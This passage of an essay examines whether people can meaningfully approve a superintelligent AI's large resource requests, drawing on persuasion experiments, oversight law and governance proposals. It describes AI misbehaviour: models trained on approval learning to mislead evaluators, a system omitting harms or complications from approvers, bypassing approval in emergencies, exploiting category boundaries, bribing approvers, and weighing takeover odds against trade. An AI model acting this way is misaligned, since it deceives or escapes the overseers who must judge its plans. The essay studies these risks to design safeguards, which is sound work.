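The largest attempt to build these tools is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA (2025) described a £59 million plan to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs, and to show how "gatekeeper" AI systems, which are close to automated approvers, could identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), ARIA announced that the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems, because general ones were improving so quickly,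 and would concentrate on the verification tools. The programme director, Ammann, wrote in her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Her predecessor, David Dalrymple, has warned that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026).

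Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme's initial focus is cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading example was a verified firewall for systems such as power grids. Similar work on the software a bank uses to check signatures might help an approval requirement sooner than a certificate for a collider would.

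### Requests that persuade

The evidence that AI systems can persuade people is now strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI persuader. AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public, 5.6 further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 further than professional canvassers.

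They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Many of them later practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place. Their gap to the AI then narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points, both measured with a slightly different analysis.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Talking to canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

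The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up.

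These participants were survey volunteers with little at stake, and their partners were trying to persuade them. A panel with a year and a staff of critics should do better, and a system whose only goal is to inform might not use the same methods. But developers can train a system to persuade without intending to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained to win people's approval learned to convince evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Rewarding correct answers instead increased correctness, but approval rose only slightly or fell.

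If a superintelligence writes its own request, approvers should therefore treat feeling convinced as weak evidence that the request is sound. Hiring a brilliant human to argue the other side may not help much, since the debaters lost too. Restricting the exchange looks more promising. Approvers could accept only written answers of limited length, have someone else rewrite the request in plain language, and require a source for each claim. A short request can leave more out, however, so approvers could receive a brief summary while critics receive the complete plan and report whatever the summary omits.

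Waiting may also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Approvers could stop all contact with the system for several months before voting, a short delay for a 12-year construction project. Sound arguments may fade from memory too, so the approvers would need to reread the evidence, preferably in the version someone else wrote.

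### What an honest request would contain

Developers can also train systems to give advice that improves people's decisions. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft text for the documents that developers use to shape their models' behaviour, though its author calls the conclusions very tentative. Under the draft, the AI leaves the decision to the user. It points out when a decision is unusually consequential and asks whether the user should take more time, get more information or involve other people. It also suggests options the user hasn't considered, openly raises important considerations the user didn't ask about, and states disagreement directly and without manipulation.

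In one of the draft's examples, the head of an AI company asks an AI whether to pause development after worrying test results. Ideally, the AI would suggest alternatives, such as a 90-day pause with fixed criteria, and ask whether the board and outside auditors should take part. Forethought tried the question on existing models, which mostly went straight into a detailed analysis and rarely questioned how the person was making the decision.

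In the collider case, a system following the draft would tell its approvers that a cheaper study might be worth trying first and that they should consult the people living above the tunnel. But the draft was written for an adviser helping with somebody else's decision, and here the adviser is also the applicant. That makes it dangerous to follow the draft's rule that the AI should hold back a consideration if the user would probably find it preachy or irrelevant. The system might not mention the lake because it predicted that the approvers wouldn't care.

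A system that requests large resources should meet a stricter standard. It should describe every substantial effect on other people, whether or not the approvers seem interested, along with the best alternative and the strongest case against the plan. It should also state what it is unsure about and what the results would let others do. Approvers can't verify all of this, but critics can try to disprove specific written statements. If inspectors later find an omission, that is evidence that the system's next request deserves less trust.

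### Refusing whatever the approvers don't understand

Approvers always have a simpler option, which is to refuse any request they can't follow. The system then has to explain itself or do without the collider. Whether this is sensible depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a good project gains $G$, a bad one loses $L$, and refusing leaves things as they are. If $p$ is the probability that the project is good, approval is worthwhile on average only if

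$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Approvers should be at least 91 per cent sure that a project will turn out well if the possible loss is ten times the possible gain, and 99.9 per cent sure if it is a thousand times the gain. In Carro's experiments, people who reported at least 85 per cent confidence after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time. At that reliability, approval makes sense only if the possible loss is less than three times the gain. For projects that could do lasting harm, approvers should therefore refuse by default until they have much better evidence than their own confidence.

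A strict rule would limit a superintelligence to plans that people can follow. This would block good projects along with bad ones, and might exclude many of the system's most valuable ideas. Waiting ten years for a theory of the fundamental forces may harm nobody. But suppose the system asks to build a vaccine factory during an epidemic that kills 1,000 people a week, and the approvers need six months to understand the design. About 26,000 people could die because of the delay. In such cases, doing nothing has a value far below zero, and the formula must include that loss.

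Approvers can ask for a plan that is easier to understand, even if it is more expensive. If a collider made from familiar components cost 20 per cent more, the extra 3 billion francs would buy a design that human engineers could examine. Approvers could also approve the test boreholes first and decide on the tunnel later, as long as they don't treat the money already spent as a reason to continue.

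Refusal by default also depends on approvers knowing when they don't understand, and people often misjudge this. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. Approvers could test themselves similarly by explaining the collider plan to independent engineers before voting, which would be harder to fake than passing Schulman's quiz. Even then, they might perfectly explain a plan that omits any mention of the lake. If the system learned that its approvers refuse complicated requests, it would also have a reason to leave the complications out.

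## Who gives permission and whether the rule lasts

The fifth premise of the argument is that the right people hold the power to approve and keep it. A panel can understand the collider request and still give the wrong answer, because its members profit from the project or don't care about the people it would harm.

### Five possible approvers

The *user* who gave the order is the easiest person to ask for approval. The physicists know what they asked for and can answer the same day. But they want the result, and many of the burdens would fall on others, such as the people above the tunnel. User approval works best for purchases that mainly affect the user, like the trip to London in OpenAI's example.

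The *developer* knows more about the system's faults and can compare the request with those from other copies of the same model. But it also sells the system, and if it charges for computing, it earns money from a project it approves and may lose the customer if it refuses.

A regulator can employ geologists and accelerator engineers and has no stake in the result. Its main weakness is capture, which means it comes to serve the industry it oversees, often because it depends on that industry for information and its staff go on to work there.

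A *legislature* can represent the people who live above a collider's tunnel and weigh the collider against hospitals. But it has little time for detail, and its members compete for control of important subjects. After the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a single select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A collider planned by an AI system would concern the committees on science, energy, taxes and security.

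An *international body* makes sense when the effects cross borders. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an authority that could inspect and restrict any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and suggested tracking energy as well as compute. Such a body would oversee AI developers, but it could also judge the systems' requests to build things. It would be slow, and it would depend on governments that can leave or stop funding it.

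These approvers can divide the work by size. The physicists might approve anything up to 10,000 francs, a regulator anything up to 100 million, and a legislature anything larger, with an international body added if a project affects other countries. Whoever keeps each project's running total would then also decide who judges it.

### How people approve colliders now

CERN's member states make its largest decisions through a Council in which each has one vote, although richer states pay more. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members supported building the Large Hadron Collider. Germany and Britain held out because they wanted France and Switzerland, the host countries, to pay a larger share. That December the Council approved a cheaper plan to install the magnets in two stages. Two years later, after countries outside CERN had offered money, the Council agreed to build the machine in a single stage.

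The United States had meanwhile abandoned a larger machine. The Superconducting Super Collider was to be an 87-kilometre ring in Texas with almost three times the collision energy of CERN's. President Reagan endorsed it in 1987, when its estimated cost was $4.4 billion. The estimate rose to more than $8 billion in 1991 and about $11 billion in 1993. The House of Representatives voted to stop the project in 1992, but the Senate saved it. In October 1993 the House rejected it again, by about two to one, and Congress cancelled it after about $2 billion had been spent and more than 20 kilometres of tunnel had been dug.

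Members of Congress had several reasons. They wanted to cut the budget deficit, auditors had criticised the project's management, and foreign governments had contributed much less than its supporters had promised. The end of the Cold War had removed much of the case for pursuing scientific prestige. The project also competed with the space station for money, and some prominent physicists in other fields thought it was a poor use of research funds.

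Many particle physicists consider the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider a mistake, since it might have found the Higgs boson years before CERN did in 2012. But the cancellation shows that approvers can change their minds after construction has started. Congress voted on the collider's funding every year, so it could respond as the cost estimate rose. An approver who signs only once during a 12-year project can't do that, unless the approval is limited to the first stage.

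Congress and CERN's members had power over the colliders because they were paying for them. The physicists had to ask for money every year because nobody else would provide it. A superintelligence that earned 15 billion francs by trading or selling inventions wouldn't need a budget vote, so its plans might never reach a legislature. A law would have to require the approval decision that is now made as part of setting a budget. Legislators would also need different grounds for that decision. Most objections to the Texas collider were about its cost to taxpayers, and they wouldn't apply to a machine that cost taxpayers nothing, even if it was dangerous.

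### What the law required by December 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't generally require the system to wait for a person's consent before acting.

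When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by recognising a face in a crowd, one paragraph requires at least two competent people to confirm the result separately before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this check in policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring workers and running the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Designing colliders is not a listed use. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so it might not cover the physicists' system at all.

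The United States chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. The first is internal controls that monitor for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop models from gaining unintended access to technical systems. The others are an internal team that checks those controls, outside auditors, and oversight by the board. The accord's title is misleading, because the accord covers today's models. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

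According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that the companies would have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. The controls might cover a system that breaks into a data centre to use its chips, but they don't cover one that rents the same chips with its own money.

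Several bills before Congress would give officials power to stop AI systems. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Another bill would ban the release of superintelligence. Under the first two, a system could start using large resources without prior approval, and an official would have to notice and object.

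None of these laws, bills or promises requires an AI system to get permission before using large resources. The nearest thing is local resistance to data centres. In November 2026, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and such limits apply whether a person or an AI system ordered the building.

### What waiting costs

Suppose an AI agent has a job with ten steps of one hour each, and one step needs an approval that takes 24 hours. The job takes 34 hours. A rival with no approval rule finishes in 10, so it is 3.4 times as fast. In general, if the work takes $W$ and the waiting takes $D$, the rival is faster by a factor of

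$$\frac{W+D}{W}=1+\frac{D}{W}.$$

The cost of the rule therefore depends on how long people take compared with the machine.

| Job | Time working | Time waiting | Rival's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of one hour | 10 hours | 24 hours | 3.4 times |
| The same steps at ten times the speed | 1 hour | 24 hours | 25 times |
| A collider built at human pace | 12 years | 6 months | 1.04 times |
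| A collider built ten times faster | 14 months | 6 months | 1.4 times |

As systems get faster, a 24-hour wait for approval delays more work, so the pressure to drop the rule grows just as the systems become more dangerous. A rule limited to very large projects delays much less. The system can also do other work while it waits. A company with many unrelated jobs might complete almost as many as a rival that doesn't wait, with each job finished a day later. The delay does the most harm to a company racing for a single prize, such as a patent or a military advantage.

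Companies already feel this pressure. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the pause had "a real competitive cost" and complains that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that The Washington Post found OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models despite public calls to slow down.

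Pressure can also weaken a rule without anyone repealing it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes three ways in which fixed limits on an imaginary governing superintelligence would give way, and they apply to an approval requirement with little change. In the first, legislators see that the system has done well and raise the threshold from 10 million francs to 100 million, then to a billion. In the second, the system acts without permission in an epidemic and succeeds, and parliament excuses it afterwards. In the third, a project falls between two categories, and the system has good arguments for the one that needs no approval.

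Each problem needs its own remedy, and Rost suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change, crisis rules written in advance and an independent body to settle boundaries. Emergency exemptions need the most care. The Roman statesman Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, won his war in 16 days and resigned, although the law allowed him six months. Rome could expect him to resign because he lived among people who could punish or disgrace him. In the twentieth century, governments often kept their emergency powers long after the emergency. An exemption from approval should therefore expire automatically on a fixed date unless the approvers renew it, and the system should have to stop the exempted work when it expires.

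### Losing influence one decision at a time

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. Governments serve people partly because they need workers to tax and soldiers who will obey, and companies do so partly because they need staff and customers. If AI systems do the work, earn the money and fight the wars, those needs disappear, and institutions have less reason to do what people want. The losses reinforce each other, because whoever has economic power can influence the law, and changes in the law can move more economic power to machines.

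An approval requirement can fail if the approvers' institutions depend on the companies they regulate. Suppose a government gets most of its income from taxes on a few AI-run companies. One of them wants to build a collider, and a parliamentary committee is about to refuse permission. The company can threaten to move abroad, and voters no longer pay enough tax to replace the revenue the government would lose. Parliament therefore stops refusing such requests, although it keeps the formal right to do so.

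Aguirre, who designed the compute governor, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that superintelligent systems would absorb power instead of granting it to their builders. The builders expect to direct the system, but they could follow only a small fraction of its decisions and would have to delegate the rest. Each time they insisted on deciding, their organisation would fall behind, so they would insist less often. On this view, the person who approves the collider would sign whatever the system submits, like a monarch signing what the ministers put forward.

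Human ownership of the machines may not preserve the rule if owners compete, because the owner who gives the machines the most freedom may earn the most and be able to buy out the others. An owner with no rivals can order machines that serve faithfully to respect the approvers, and can use some of the profits to protect the rule.

The leaders of AI companies argued publicly about such a handover in November 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in a February interview with The New York Times that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In November he denied wanting people to surrender their free will and wrote that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. The February remark has a real argument behind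 it, because if an AI system makes fewer fatal mistakes than a surgeon or an air traffic controller, more people die when the human stays in charge. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of decision because people may be unable to reverse the handovers as a whole, even if each one is sensible.

### Approval as protection from competitors

The opposite danger is that the rule lasts because it benefits the wrong people. Schulman feared that such rules would be kept to protect jobs. A rule about very large projects protects few jobs, but it can protect established companies.

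In about 35 American states, for example, a hospital needs a "certificate of need" before it can add certain facilities. Many of these states also require one for expensive equipment. New York introduced the first such law in 1964, and Congress encouraged other states to follow ten years later, hoping to prevent wasteful spending. Existing hospitals can usually object to a newcomer's application, so a hospital with the only scanner in town can argue that the town doesn't need a second. Federal competition authorities have criticised these laws for years. Congress withdrew its support in the 1980s, but most states kept their laws.

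This approval requirement is triggered by a large use of resources and has outlasted much of its original justification. A rule for AI systems could do the same. Drug companies might oppose a system's plan for a cheaper factory and call their objection a safety concern. Legislators could reduce the risk by allowing refusals only for specified harms, requiring published reasons and excluding lost profits as a ground for refusal. They might also set deadlines, but a missed deadline should send the request to another approver. If silence counted as consent, a system could get approval by submitting more requests than anyone could answer.

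### The power of the people who approve

An official who can refuse a superintelligence's projects can demand favours in return for approval. The official might approve a collider on condition that a relative's company supplies the concrete, or that the system first helps with an election. The temptation grows with the system's capabilities, and could be far greater than for a planning officer deciding on a few houses, because the official controls what the most capable machine in the world may build.

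The danger is greatest if the same people give the orders and approve them. A president who could do both might order the system to build ten thousand armed drones and approve the request himself, which would satisfy the rule without protecting anyone. Someone who can only refuse requests can obstruct and extort but can't start anything, so different people should hold the power to propose and the power to approve. The system could still offer the approver a favour in exchange for approval, which is one reason to stop it from contacting approvers privately.

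Several approvers are harder to corrupt than one. Suppose each of five bodies approves 20 per cent of bad projects and 90 per cent of good ones, and their errors are independent.

| Who must agree | Bad projects approved | Good projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 20% | 90% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.03% | 59% |

Requiring approval from three of five bodies stops more bad projects and blocks fewer good ones than relying on a single body. Requiring all five to approve stops nearly all bad projects, but it also blocks four in ten good ones and gives each body a veto that it can trade for favours.

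These arrangements assume that somebody has the right to decide. Most land and minerals on Earth have an owner, but a superintelligence's projects could soon require resources that nobody owns, since the largest collider in Lacki's calculations would be far wider than the Earth's orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise what their companies and citizens do there, which is closer to an approval requirement than anything in AI law. But the treaty lets each government approve projects by its own companies and citizens, and since 2015 American law has let citizens own what they extract from an asteroid. A single national agency could therefore permit a system to start using up material in which every other country, and everyone not yet born, might have an interest.

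Approval is hard to withdraw once a system is far away. Light takes a little over four hours to travel between the Earth and Neptune, so a system there would wait more than eight hours for an answer. A system at the nearest star would wait eight and a half years. If the system can build copies of itself from local material, the last practical moment to refuse is before the first launch, so the approver has to judge in advance everything the copies might ever do.

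### When separate checks fail together

The table above shows that five mediocre approvers can be better than one, provided their mistakes are independent. Rost gives a reason to doubt that they would be. He compares how people now keep powerful institutions in check with what would happen under a superintelligence. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governor and replace her, so the other two checks are strong even though transparency is weak.

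All three checks depend on somebody outside the institution being able to tell whether it is doing well. Legislators can judge a central bank because they can see the inflation rate and hire their own economists. If a superintelligence is far beyond everyone who oversees it, they can't follow its explanations, judge its answers or know when to impose a penalty, so all three checks weaken at the same time. Rost finds the same pattern at a higher level, where public justification, accountability and the power to contest decisions all need overseers who can evaluate the system for themselves.

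In the collider example, a regulator, a parliamentary committee and an international panel might all rely on the same 4,000 pages of mathematics. If the system's argument misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the others. In the extreme case, their errors are identical, and requiring approval from three of five bodies lets through 20 per cent of bad projects, the same share as a single body would.

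Rost's argument is conceptual, with no experiment. One objection is that he rigged it by applying theories of democracy to something they were never meant for. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. A larger limitation here is that his superintelligence has authority over people, while the physicists' system only asks for permission. Approvers can still refuse a plan they don't understand, if they notice that they don't understand it. Rost also thinks better institutional design might keep a mandate from expanding and avoid dependence on one system, for instance by having several superintelligences check each other. Giving each approving body different advisers and evidence could make their errors more independent.

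### Never building the system

Some people reject the question of who should approve a superintelligence's plans because they think nobody should build one yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, a limit some published models have already exceeded. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need its approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise developers could train ever more capable systems with the same amount of computing.

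Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. If each H100 performs about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, 16 of them can perform $10^{22}$ operations in a week but need about two years to perform $10^{24}$. A hidden group with a legal number of chips could do some unapproved training but would take a long time to cross the main limit.

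Requiring approval to build a superintelligence has a great advantage because the applicants are people. The approvers judge a request from human engineers about a machine that doesn't exist yet, so nothing in the process is much cleverer than they are. They don't need a theory of what a superintelligence wants, and nobody has to stop one from going ahead. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable by the standards people apply to other risks, such as nuclear power. If they are right that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build a superintelligence, a permission rule for a finished one comes too late.

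They acknowledge that the treaty would give up benefits of more capable AI, end the United States' lead, expose secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. It also needs nearly every country to take part. They estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. They also acknowledge that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist.

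### Keeping the gap small

In November 2026, Altman argued that companies should continue to build more capable AI but limit how far it gets ahead of people. In the post that accompanied his essay with Brockman, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full, he wrote that systems "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The essay applies this even to perfectly aligned AI. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it.

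They also reject a gradual handover. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Altman's view that preventing a takeover requires taking into account competitive pressure and both accidental and deliberate transfers of control. He takes the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe seriously, and he thinks companies can avoid it by agreeing on common standards.

The best argument for this position comes from the evidence on oversight. Weaker AI judges did worse as the capability gap between them and the systems they oversaw grew, and Rost's separate checks fail together only when the gap is extreme. Limiting the gap would therefore protect the approver's ability to judge, which choosing a different approver cannot do by itself. People could have a system good enough to design a useful collider and still understand the design.

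Much depends on measuring the gap. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other tests. If a language model gives probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$ to the $N$ words that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Perplexity is easy to compute, though comparing models that divide text differently requires a common unit. But two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in how well they plan, persuade or conceal. The essay gives no figure for the first threshold, but suggests that passing it should depend on whether people can still monitor the system, which is closer to what an approver needs.

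The pressures that weaken an approval rule can also weaken a limit that is allowed to rise, and OpenAI earns more when its models are more capable. OpenAI responds that the standards must bind its competitors too. This makes the proposal more like the treaty, because a limit on intelligence needs inspectors just as a ban does.

### Giving the system property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving capable AI systems more freedom by letting them own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. They propose this to protect humans, whether or not the systems have any moral claim to rights.

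"AI Rights for Human Safety" describes the default relationship between people and a powerful AI with different goals as a prisoner's dilemma. People can switch the system off or retrain it whenever they like, so it has nothing to lose by attacking first, and people who know this have a reason to strike before it does. Both would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Rights change these incentives by making trade possible. A system that can own money and enforce a contract gains from dealing with people year after year, and it would lose those gains in a war. On this view, an approval requirement may make matters worse, because a system that people can refuse forever has less reason to cooperate with them.

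A simple inequality shows when this should work. Let $T$ be what the system expects from peaceful trade, $V$ what it would get by taking everything, and $w$ its chance of success. If failure leaves it with nothing, it prefers peace when

$$T>wV.$$

If trade is worth 30 to an AI and taking everything is worth 100, peace is better for it as long as $w$, the chance of a successful takeover, is below 30 per cent. That chance might be this low for a system of roughly human ability. For a superintelligence, $w$ could be close to 1, and peace would then be better only if trade were worth almost as much to it as owning the world.

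Defenders can reply that trade can benefit both sides even when they are unequal. If the system's time is worth 1,000 francs an hour in physics, it should hire a person at 50 francs an hour to guard the tunnel, even if the system would be the better guard. But this argument depends on the system's time being scarce. If it can run another copy of itself for one franc an hour, it has no reason to hire the person.

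Property rights wouldn't necessarily rule out an approval requirement. People who own land still need permission to build on it, and companies need approval for large mergers. A system could own 15 billion francs, be sure nobody would confiscate them, and still have to ask before spending them on a collider. It would probably accept that more readily if it had won approval for past projects and could appeal a refusal. Salib and Goldstein's argument applies to how approvers should behave as well as to what systems may own, since even a patient system has little to gain by asking if every request is refused.
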